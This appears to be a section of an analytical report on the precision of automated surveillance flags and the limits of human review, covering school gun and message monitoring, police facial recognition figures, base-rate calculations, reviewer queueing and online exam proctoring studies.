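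Omnilert first said that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The superintendent of schools also said that the program had done what it was supposed to do. By November 2026 the company had apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It still defended its policy of sending people anything that could be a firearm, arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The district had meanwhile accepted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators. It had claimed that principals received training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs.

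Omnilert is right that the district's reviewers did their job. The problem was that the system sent the alert to principals and police officers before those reviewers had looked at it, which the complaint attributes to the district's configuration. The district could have held back those alerts until its safety staff had decided, which at Kenwood would have taken two minutes. If the gun had been real, people in the building would have lost two minutes of warning. That is a serious drawback, but the district expected principals to leave the decision to its safety staff anyway. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and have them all use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format.

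At Kenwood, a person at Omnilert approved the image before the school or emergency services heard of it, and the armed response still followed. The founder of VOLT AI, a competitor, said in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he did not believe such an incident would happen with his product, because a person confirms the threat before the school or emergency services hear of it. That review would have prevented the armed response only if VOLT AI's reviewer had judged the image better than Omnilert's did. The same is true of ZeroEyes, where an employee's confirmation alerts the police and the facility's staff at the same time.

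The inspector general's figures show that successive reviews remove most flags. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 detections would lead to about 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls. The complaint says that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, and The New Republic attributes a similar figure to the inspector general. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was about whether alerts required a police call, and that some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

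The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, which detects objects and does not use a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. A test of the software can't answer that question, because the question is about what the principal did with the alert.

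### Gaggle's two rounds of review

Gaggle's staff review the flags first, and school officials decide what to do about those that get through. Deepfake Watch reports that the software covers about 6 million students in 1,500 US school districts. An alert can have a broader range of consequences than one in an exam. In Lawrence, Kansas, these range from sending the student to an administrator to online counselling, according to News From The States.

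Officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of their alerts, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that used the school district's records. They received about four alerts a day and took a little over 400 seriously in total. Homework accounted for about a quarter of the alerts they dismissed.

These figures reflect school officials' judgments and don't directly measure how often Gaggle was wrong. Officials can dismiss a real problem, and they may apply different criteria from Gaggle's moderators. A moderator who knows nothing about a pupil may reasonably forward a story about suicide that an English teacher would recognise as an assignment. One student told the Associated Press that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". But if officials dismiss most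 of the flags that moderators confirm, the school is still doing much of the sorting that it pays the company for.

In one case in Lawrence, the system acted before the school had reviewed the flag. Gaggle flagged photographs from a photography class as possible nudity, and the principal's office summoned the students. The software had already deleted the pictures from their Google Drives. Some students proved it was a false alarm with copies on their own devices. A student without a copy would have had to dispute the flag without the evidence. The district says it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, which makes this one of the few cases where a reviewer's decision visibly changed what the system did afterwards.

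In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had been teasing her about her tan replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring everyone to report threats of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a law leaves schools little room to review a flag further, because once an official treats a message as a threat, the official must report it and the police have to judge whether it was a joke.

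Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the product is meant to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the incident as a "teachable moment". Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that such software has made police involvement in pupils' lives routine, even at home. Both could be right, because Gaggle does not control what a school does with an alert.

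Alerts about self-harm can also do harm, even when no crime is involved. In Polk County, Florida, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric examination, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a life, but an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, said that many children remember such an examination as traumatic. In Lawrence, officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member defended it as a trade "for the greater good". But a group of students has sued the district in federal court over what they call "drag-net searches", the Lawrence Journal-World reported. The district declined to comment on the case.

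A flagged document can stay in a school's records even if the flag leads to nothing and staff close the case within minutes. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring software, they were inadvertently given access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The documents had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. The software's alerts had included a search for "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" and a gay teenager's diary about homophobic parents, as Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reported.

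## Precision when the behaviour sought is rare

School officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts that Gaggle's staff had already confirmed, and in Baltimore County fewer than one in a hundred forwarded gun alerts required a call to the police. Weak software could explain these figures, but so could the rarity of the behaviour. If very few people do what a system looks for, a small error rate among everyone else is enough to produce more false flags than correct ones.

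### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate. Call them b, r and f. A share b of all monitored cases involves the behaviour, and the system flags a share r of those, so correct flags make up b × r of all cases. The other cases, a share of 1 − b, are innocent. The system flags a share f of them, so false flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

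precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a probability, applied to flags.

Suppose a university holds 10,000 exam sessions and students cheat in 2% of them. Its software has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the 200 sessions with cheating and 490 of the 9,800 honest sessions. Reviewers receive 650 flags, of which 160 are correct, a precision of about 25%. The earlier example of 1,000 sessions had the same recall and false positive rate but a precision of 64%, because students cheated in 10% of the sessions. The table extends the comparison to rarer behaviour.

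| Base rate | Correct flags per 10,000 sessions | False flags | Precision | False positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.18% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.009% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because almost everyone is innocent in all four.

At a base rate of 2%, the flags still help an instructor with little time decide which sessions to open first. A session picked at random has a 2% chance of involving cheating, a flagged session 25%, and an unflagged one 0.4%. But if the instructor reported every flagged student, three in four of those reported would not have cheated.

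To reach 90% precision, the software could raise only one false flag for every nine correct ones. With 160 correct flags, that allows about 18 false ones among 9,800 honest sessions, a false positive rate of 0.18%, or about one twenty-eighth of the earlier rate. Better recall would barely help, because even if the software caught all 200 cases, precision would rise only to 29% with the same 490 false flags.

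Suppose instead that a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.18% but also cuts recall to 20%. The software then raises 40 correct flags and 18 false ones. Precision rises to 69%, which helps the reviewer greatly, but 160 of the 200 cases never enter the queue.

The formula also requires a base rate, which nobody knows for online exams. If students cheated in 30% of sessions instead of 2%, the software in the example would have a precision of 87%. A vendor and a student's lawyer could therefore agree on the software's error rates and still disagree about whether a typical flag is right.

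In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to software that watches computer systems for attackers. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits what such software can do, contrary to what people in the field had thought. A later version of the paper (Axelsson, 2000) includes the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

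When the behaviour is rare, at least half of the flags will be correct only if the false positive rate is no higher than roughly the recall times the base rate. If one person in 10,000 is a real case, even a system that catches every real case must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000 for half the flags to be correct.

### Two percentages for the same cameras

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia used live facial recognition in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of which were incorrect. The force gives the incorrect alerts as "0.00065%" and calls the system highly accurate.

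The 0.00065% figure is the share of scanned faces that led to a wrong alert, which is practically the false positive rate. It is easily mistaken for the chance that an alert is wrong. Precision depends on the share of alerts that were wrong, which was nine of 292, or 3.1% (one in 32). The two percentages differ by a factor of about 4,700 because only one face in about 4,700 set off an alert.

Partway through the trial, the force had reported more than 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight errors. The errors made up 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* used these numbers to argue that police should publish both percentages, along with the resulting stops and any errors discovered later. Only one of the next 83 alerts was wrong, so precision was somewhat better by the end, but with so few errors, two or three more would have changed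 it noticeably.

In *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), London's Metropolitan Police also calculates its "False Alert Rate" by dividing false alerts by faces seen rather than by total alerts, which makes the rate look much lower. In Cricklewood on 3 August, the cameras scanned an estimated 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. The reported rate is 0.028%, although one alert in six was wrong. The rate reported for Uxbridge on 1 October, 0.00008%, is a hundred times too low even by the force's own method, since one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%.

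### What live face matching has achieved

The Metropolitan Police's precision is very high by either measure across the 2026 record, which runs from 6 January to 16 October. The rows add up to 2,878 alerts from about 4.6 million faces, and the force confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, or 0.6%. The totals are approximate because a few rows contain slips.

The Metropolitan Police's last annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025, and the force had not published another by November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Jacques (2025) reports in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* that 203 deployments that year produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Officers did not stop four of the ten wrongly flagged people and spoke to the other six for less than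 five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

The force also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. It mounted them on lampposts and other street furniture, monitored them remotely and switched them on only when officers were on the street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras during 24 operations, with 173 arrests and one false alert. The force does not give the total number of alerts, but if each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 173 correct alerts and precision was at least 99.4%.

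| Police use of live face matching | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | about 4.6 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | over 470,000 | not published | 1 | 0.0002% | at most 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
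| British railway stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The Croydon pilot and the 2026 record overlap in time, so their figures can't be added together.

Face matching did much worse in its early years. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University London, evaluated six of the Metropolitan Police's first ten trials and found that only 8 of 42 matches were correct, the New Statesman reports. Across UK forces, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, and true ones have outnumbered false ones every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. Better algorithms, higher thresholds and larger watchlists could each have caused this change, but the yearly counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

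Biometric Update reports that British Transport Police spent more than £320,000 and nearly 100 hours of police time on the railway trial's 18 deployments. The algorithm probably did not cause the poor result. The force uses NEC's NeoFace M40 for the trial's extension to the Underground, and police in Western Australia used the same algorithm. The Australian cameras raised more false alerts per face than the railway ones, but they found 283 people who were on the list.

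Police can influence the base rate through their choice of location and watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 25 alerts from about 41,000 faces in Brixton on 27 February, but only one from about 28,000 near Leicester Square on 6 August. The railway trial looked for people wanted for serious offences, as City AM reported when the trial began. The Western Australian watchlist also included missing people and people under legal restrictions, and about half of its correct alerts concerned registered sex offenders. A longer watchlist gives the software more chances to make a false match, but also means that more of the people walking past are on the list. A force can therefore improve its precision by looking for more people, without changing the software.

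### Why behaviour is harder to flag than a face

About one face in 1,600 led to an alert in London in 2026, so the people sought were far rarer than the cheats in the exam example. At the exam software's false positive rate of 5%, the cameras would have raised about 230,000 false alerts. Even at 0.18%, the rate that gave the exam software a precision of 90%, they would have raised more than 8,000 false alerts, and only about a quarter of all alerts would have been correct. Face matching succeeds because its false positive rate is thousands of times lower than the exam software's 5%.

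The error rate is far lower per comparison than per face, because the software compares each face with everyone on the watchlist, usually 17,000 to 18,500 people. Seventeen false alerts in 4.6 million faces is roughly one per five billion comparisons. The rate can be this low because pictures of two different people seldom look alike enough to pass a high threshold. The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 in every 2026 deployment. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found no false identifications at 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. Fussey, a professor who studies police surveillance, disputes that the tests assessed false matches at that setting. In any case, a laboratory would need to run about 800,000 faces without a false match to establish, with 95% confidence,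 an error rate as low as London's, so the deployments are better evidence on this point than a small test.

Raising the threshold works less well for behaviour, because innocent and guilty acts can look the same. A student who leans out of the picture may be picking up a pen or reading notes on the floor. A child walking close behind a parent moves much like a fare evader who follows someone through the gates. In these cases, neither a sharper camera nor a higher score would reveal the person's intention, whether they had permission, or what lies outside the picture.

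In Song and Lee's tests on crime footage, the threshold that flagged 1% of normal frames had a precision of about 59%, but only because anomalous frames were so common in the test. In a feed where one frame in 1,000 is anomalous, the same threshold would have a precision of 1.6%. The Metropolitan Police's false positive rate is more than 2,000 times lower than that 1%, though it is based on people rather than frames.

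Long recordings also make false flags more likely, because a two-hour exam contains 14,400 half-second windows and one false flag in any of them is enough to mark the session. If errors were independent, keeping false flags to 5% of honest sessions would require a detector to make no more than one mistake in about 280,000 windows. Keeping them to 0.18% would require no more than one in about 8 million. The requirement is less severe in practice because errors cluster, as when a student with a tic or a noisy dog produces many of them. Merging events and ignoring brief ones also helps.

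A watchlist also gives the reviewer something to check a flag against. An officer can compare the face with a photograph of a named person, stop the flagged person and ask for identification. An instructor who sees a student repeatedly glance to the left has no comparable reference, and asking the student whether they cheated rarely settles the matter.

The advantage shrinks when police search a database for somebody whose name they don't know. Police use live cameras to look for people they have already identified, but a search that starts with a picture from a crime scene may return a lookalike because the offender isn't in the database. The New Statesman describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police arrested at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he said he had never been. The high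 precision of the London vans is no evidence that a match from this kind of search is right.

Rare behaviour can still be easy to flag. If a camera detects a person in an exam room that must be empty, the event is clear and almost always matters. Precision is likely to be lowest where the behaviour is rare and resembles something harmless that people do often, such as looking away from a screen.

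### What counts as a correct flag

All these calculations assume that someone knows which flags were right. In live face matching, an officer can usually find out within minutes. Even so, the Metropolitan Police's 2026 record lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Presumably the match looked right on the screen but officers did not verify the person's identity. If all 50 were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to about 2.3%. Precision would still be high, so this gap matters little in London today.

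Including unverified matches made a much bigger difference to precision in the early trials. According to the New Statesman, police never apprehended four of the eight people whom Murray counted as correctly identified, so nobody could verify those matches. Precision in the six trials was 19% with the four included and 10% without them.

Precision is far more open to dispute in gunshot detection, where microphones pick up loud bangs and software reports likely gunfire to the police. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts in a year. Officers find a victim, a witness or spent cartridges after 200 of them, clear signs of fireworks after 50, and nothing after the other 750. An auditor who counts only confirmed gunfire as correct will report a precision of 20%, while a company that counts every alert as correct unless someone disproves it will report 95%.

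The company can fairly point out that someone may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and that cartridges are easy to miss in the dark. But officers would also expect to find nothing after a car backfired. An honest report would therefore count the 750 unresolved alerts separately and give all three numbers. Firing test shots at known places would measure recall but would not establish precision, which depends on how many real shots, fireworks and backfiring cars the microphones pick up in an ordinary year.

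In exams, a flag can often be checked only against the reviewer's own verdict. Precision measured this way is the share of flags that reviewers confirm, so it would be 100% if they confirmed every flag. Suppose the reviewers in the 10,000-session example confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 20% of the false ones. They would confirm 144 correct flags and 98 false ones, or 242 of 650. The university would record a precision of 37%, when the true figure is 25%.

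Researchers can avoid this by asking volunteers to cheat in a mock exam, so that everyone knows who did. But then the researchers also choose the base rate. If half of the volunteers cheat, the software in the example will have a precision of 94%, compared with 25% when 2% cheat, even though its recall and false positive rate are the same. A university that reads such a result should recalculate precision using the study's recall and false positive rate and its own estimate of the share of students who cheat. This assumes that real cheats behave like the volunteers.

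A flag can identify the right person without being evidence of an offence. More than a third of the alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 record led to no action, although nearly all of them identified the right person. Police put some people on watchlists to check that they are obeying court orders, and many are. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, live facial recognition produced 214 alerts and 121 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*. Officers also stopped and spoke to 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom were breaching their conditions. The flags for the other 79 were correct as matches but false as signs of an offence.

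Whether such a flag was worth raising depends on its purpose. Police legitimately check on people under court orders, and an officer may count a short conversation with someone who is complying as a success. A university has no similar use for an accurate flag about a dropped pen. Before comparing two systems, a buyer should therefore ask whether "correct" means that the event happened, that a rule was broken or that the response was justified.

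Even an arrest doesn't show that the person did anything wrong. By October 2025, the Metropolitan Police had made more than 1,400 arrests using live facial recognition, of which more than 1,000 had led to a charge or caution. Some of the other cases were probably still open. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from the technology, so nobody can calculate the same share for the whole country.

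## Reviewer capacity and what goes unseen

The exam software in the 10,000-session example raises 650 flags. If a reviewer needs six minutes per flag to watch the clip, check the exam rules and record a verdict, the flags take 65 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work for one person. About 49 of those hours are spent reviewing honest students, because 490 of the flags are false. The reviewer doesn't see the 40 cheats the software missed.

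### Why queues grow suddenly

Whether reviewers keep up depends on their utilisation, the share of their working time that the flags take up:

utilisation = flags per hour × hours per flag / number of reviewers

If 45 flags arrive per hour and each takes six minutes (0.1 hours), five reviewers have a utilisation of 45 × 0.1 / 5, or 90%. At 100% or more, flags arrive at least as fast as the reviewers can clear them, and the waits grow without limit. But waits become long well before that. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory, which treats the team as a single reviewer:

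average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the utilisation, and c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. The table applies the formula to one reviewer who needs six minutes per flag on average, with c = 1.

| Flags per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
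| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Going from 9 to 9.5 flags an hour adds less than 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Flags arrive in bunches, and the reviewer catches up in the quiet minutes between bunches. At 9.5 flags an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, which leaves an average of only three quiet minutes an hour.

A few long cases also lengthen the wait. Suppose nine flags in ten take two minutes to review and the tenth takes 42. The average review time is still six minutes, but c² rises to 4, and the wait at 90% utilisation rises from 54 minutes to 135. Flags wait less when several reviewers share one queue than when a lone reviewer works at the same utilisation, though waits still climb steeply near 100%.

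A live alert can lose its value in seconds. If checking a possible gun takes 30 seconds and the average wait must stay near three seconds, a lone reviewer can spend only about 10% of the shift checking alerts, and the operator has to pay for the idle time too. Live exam alerts are less urgent but have the same problem. If the software hears a student say "Hey Siri", an example from Honorlock's *13 ways to prevent cheating on online tests*, the proctor has to step in before the voice assistant answers.

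Recordings don't need immediate review, so their reviewers can be busy all day. The formula also fits recorded exams poorly, because it assumes that flags arrive at random, while exam flags arrive together when the exam ends. Five reviewers would need 13 hours each to review the 650 flags.

Students whose exams are flagged can't wait indefinitely for a review. Tilburg University in the Netherlands issued 3,425 official reports of exam irregularities in 2020, after it introduced Proctorio, up from 408 in 2019, according to Univers' *Three thousand official reports and a general pardon*. Invigilators had dismissed the trivial flags before writing these reports. An examination board then had to assess each case individually, and the chair of the law school's board said the vast majority were false alarms. Sunlight on an identity card could cause a false alarm.

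At the economics school, students sometimes didn't learn for a month that someone had reported them, and staff often advised them to register for the resit just in case. The board finally declared a general pardon, which made exams valid if students still had no result by a certain date. This cleared the backlog but also pardoned any of those students who had cheated.

### What a fixed number of reviews can find

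Suppose the university has 20 hours instead of 65, enough for 200 reviews. The share of all cheats that it can find is the recall at k, where k is the number of reviews:

recall at k = k × precision at k / number of real cases

If half of the 200 highest-ranked flags are correct, the reviewers find 100 of the 200 cheats, a recall of 50%, assuming they judge every flag correctly. If they opened 200 of the 650 flags at random, they would find about 49 cheats. A perfect ranking would put all 160 correct flags in the top 200 and raise recall to 80%. With time for only 100 reviews, no ranking could get recall above 50%.

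Reviewing the remaining 450 flags would take another 45 hours and reveal 60 more cheats. Finding each cheat takes 12 minutes of review in the first group and 45 in the second, so a university may reasonably stop partway down the list.

Spending on a better ranking of the flags is an alternative to paying for more reviews. To find 20 more cheats with the same 200 reviews, precision at 200 would have to rise from 50% to 60%. If one in five of the next 100 flags is correct, ten more hours of review would also find 20 more. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) examines this choice for an employment office with limited capacity that is trying to find the people most at risk of long-term unemployment. It uses mathematical analysis and data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Unless predictions were very poor or almost perfect,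 a small expansion of capacity usually found more of these people than an equally small improvement in prediction. An office still has to compare the costs of the two.

Their model also assumes that screening someone by mistake does no harm. This assumption is reasonable for an offer of job support but doubtful for exam flags, since a review can delay a student's grade or end in a false accusation.

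In the first semester of 2020, the University of Otago in New Zealand had far more flagged exams than it could watch. *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem* (Gourley, 2020) reports that the proctoring software ExamSoft flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams because the university had asked for broad settings. Reviewing them all at six minutes each would have taken 667 hours. The university first went through the comments attached to the flags, and its invigilators then watched 351 videos. Thirteen cases needed further investigation, and ten of them turned out to be misconduct. Meanwhile, 87 students had their grades delayed. It is hard to estimate recall from the ten confirmed cases, because nobody watched the other 6,319 flagged exams or, as far as the report shows, the 1,518 unflagged ones.

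### Ways to shorten the queue

An operator with too many flags has four main options. The table applies them to the 650 flags.

| Choice | Reviewer time | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold, so that recall falls to 20% and the false positive rate to 0.18% | 5.8 hours for 58 flags | Honest students who compete with the 160 cheats now missed, up from 40 |
| Cut reviews to two minutes | 21.7 hours | Mainly flagged students, if hurried reviewers make more mistakes |
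| Hire more reviewers | Still 65 hours, but finished sooner | Nobody bears new errors, but the university or its students pay the wages |
| Narrow the target, for example to phones and second faces | Depends on how common these flags are | Honest students who compete with people cheating in other ways |

In other settings, errors harm different people. If a school raises the threshold for flagging messages about self-harm, the pupil whose message nobody reads is harmed. A missed cheat in an exam slightly harms the whole class, and few students will ever know about it. Flagged students know they were flagged and can complain, so a university probably hears much more about false flags than about missed cheats.

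Flagging fewer kinds of behavior can also remove an unfair burden. A university that stops flagging students for looking away no longer flags those who do so because of a tic. Tilburg made its software less sensitive to certain sounds, and the chair of the economics school's examination board said that, judging by the numbers, the change seemed to have worked.

At the 11% review rate that ProctorU reported, an instructor would open about 72 of the 650 flags, which would take roughly seven hours. The unopened flags are harmless unless someone treats the software's rating as a finding and acts on it.

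The threshold can change from day to day. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that fixed thresholds on social media ignore changes in the number of posts and in the moderators' capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an AI system that answers questions should send a case to a human expert if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of a review, including the delay it causes for later cases.

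For example, suppose an error counts as a loss of 10 units, and a review counts as a loss of 1 unit when the queue is empty and 4 when it is long. The system should then send the expert every case with more than a 10% chance of error when the queue is empty, but only those above 40% when it is long. In the paper's tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference once experts fell behind. The model assumes that experts are always right.

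Under this rule, a flagged exam recording would go to a reviewer in a quiet week, but an identical one would go unreviewed in exam week. That may produce the fewest errors overall, but a university would struggle to justify it to a student whose recording was reviewed only because the exam fell in a quiet week.

Other work addresses who should get each case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which people or models are good at which cases while keeping each within its own long-run workload limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that accounts for changes in a person's performance as they handle more cases. A proctoring company with hundreds of reviewers could use either method, but an instructor working alone has nobody else to send the flags to.

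### When review becomes a formality

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on reviewers' workload as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. When the workload exceeds this limit, reviewers either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly. The institution may still report the same number of completed reviews, so the overload can go unnoticed.

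Naito argues that if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage, hiring or a stricter threshold only delays overload. With growth of 30% a year, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. The argument is about places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit any number of documents. A university with a stable number of students and exams doesn't face that kind of growth, so one good change of threshold might solve its problem for years.

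Reviewers may also have good reasons to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so when the queue is long, a rational reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and the human review that remained was increasingly approval without comment. However, the shares of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. A reviewer who approved without comment may not have read the code, or may have read it and found nothing wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that more errors got through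 as reviewers' load grew and review became thinner.

### Cases that never enter the queue

Reviewers who see only flags may not notice if the software starts to miss more cases. If an update to the exam software lowered its recall from 80% to 40%, reviewers would receive 80 correct flags and 490 false ones. If recall stayed at 80% and half as many students cheated, they would receive 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. Nobody could tell from the queue alone whether the software had got worse or fewer students had cheated.

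Software that learns from reviewers' verdicts also can't learn from the cases they never see. Saketos and colleagues note that if a system becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops sending those cases to the expert and never gets the verdicts that would correct it. Their method therefore uses a worst-case estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough verdicts.

Reviewers with access to every recording may still watch only those the software flags. In a user study reported in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021), some of the 16 participants watched all the videos to check that the system was reliable, while others skipped those without suspected cases. The tool did help participants, who missed an average of 21% of the cheating cases with it and 50% with the comparison method. But those who skipped videos could not find any cheating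 in them that the tool had missed.

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) measured recall with planted cheats at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students, all paid volunteers, took a test with Proctorio running. The researchers asked six to cheat, five to act nervously and 19 to behave as usual. The cheats chose their own methods, which were mostly technical, such as a voice call or a virtual machine (a second operating system in a window). Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles, and each student had one reviewer.

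Proctorio flagged none of the 30 students as suspicious. The reviewers caught one of the six cheats and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. The researchers then adjusted Proctorio's settings separately for each known cheat, but for three of the six they found no settings that put the student in the top 20% of suspicion scores.

The top 20% cutoff comes from Eindhoven University of Technology's recommendation that staff always review that group. Under the default settings, only one of the six students who cheated was in it, and this was also the one the reviewer caught. If staff review only the top 20%, a student below that line will never come under suspicion.

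The Twente reviewers were supposed to watch a recording in full if it scored above 30, check only the peaks if it scored between 21 and 30, and make a spot check if it scored 20 or below. Three of the cheats scored 25 or less, so their low scores also made reviewers less likely to catch them. In practice, the reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the highlights.

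Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Proctorio could catch 39% of such cheaters, it would miss all six about 5% of the time. The cheaters were also computer science students who could discuss their plans with each other, and the test only shows how Proctorio performed in 2020. But one simply used paper notes and a phone, and an earlier informal test at Twente had found cheat sheets virtually undetectable.

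A later and larger test points the same way, though it concerns proctors more than software. Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) describes undercover candidates who attempted scripted violations in more than 100 remote and test-centre exams in the United States. Proctors failed to detect over 90% of the attempts. Of the candidates who brought a hidden phone into a test-centre exam room, 85% photographed questions, and proctors caught only 18%, always after the photographs had been taken. Caveon sells a monitoring system as an alternative to relying on proctors, and it published percentages without the number of attempts.

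Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested the opposite error at Duolingo by slipping fake flags into proctors' normal work.

### Auditing unflagged sessions

A university can look for missed cheating by reviewing a random sample of the 9,350 unflagged sessions. Suppose reviewers watch 300 of them and find no cheating. If a share p of the unflagged sessions involved cheating, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%, or roughly 94 sessions. Dividing three by the sample size gives the same bound, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 160 correct flags and at most 94 missed cases, recall would be at least 63%.

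In the example, the software actually missed 40 cheats, about 0.4% of the unflagged sessions. A random sample of 300 unflagged sessions would contain one or two cheats on average, and none about 28% of the time. If the reviewers found one, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%, or 148 sessions.

The bound covers only cheating that the reviewers would recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. The bound doubles to 2% if reviewers notice half of the cheating they watch, and rises to 6%, or about 560 sessions, if they notice one case in six, as at Twente. That is far more than the 200 cheats in the whole example, so a clean audit by such reviewers would be almost worthless.

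Auditing an unflagged session also takes much longer than reviewing a flag, because there is no marked moment to jump to and the reviewer has to watch the whole session. Watching 300 one-hour exams at normal speed takes 300 hours, more than four times as long as reviewing all 650 flags. Spot checks would be quicker, but they would miss more and weaken the bound. A university with 65 hours for review could audit a few dozen sessions each term and combine the results, provided that neither the software nor the students' methods change much between terms.

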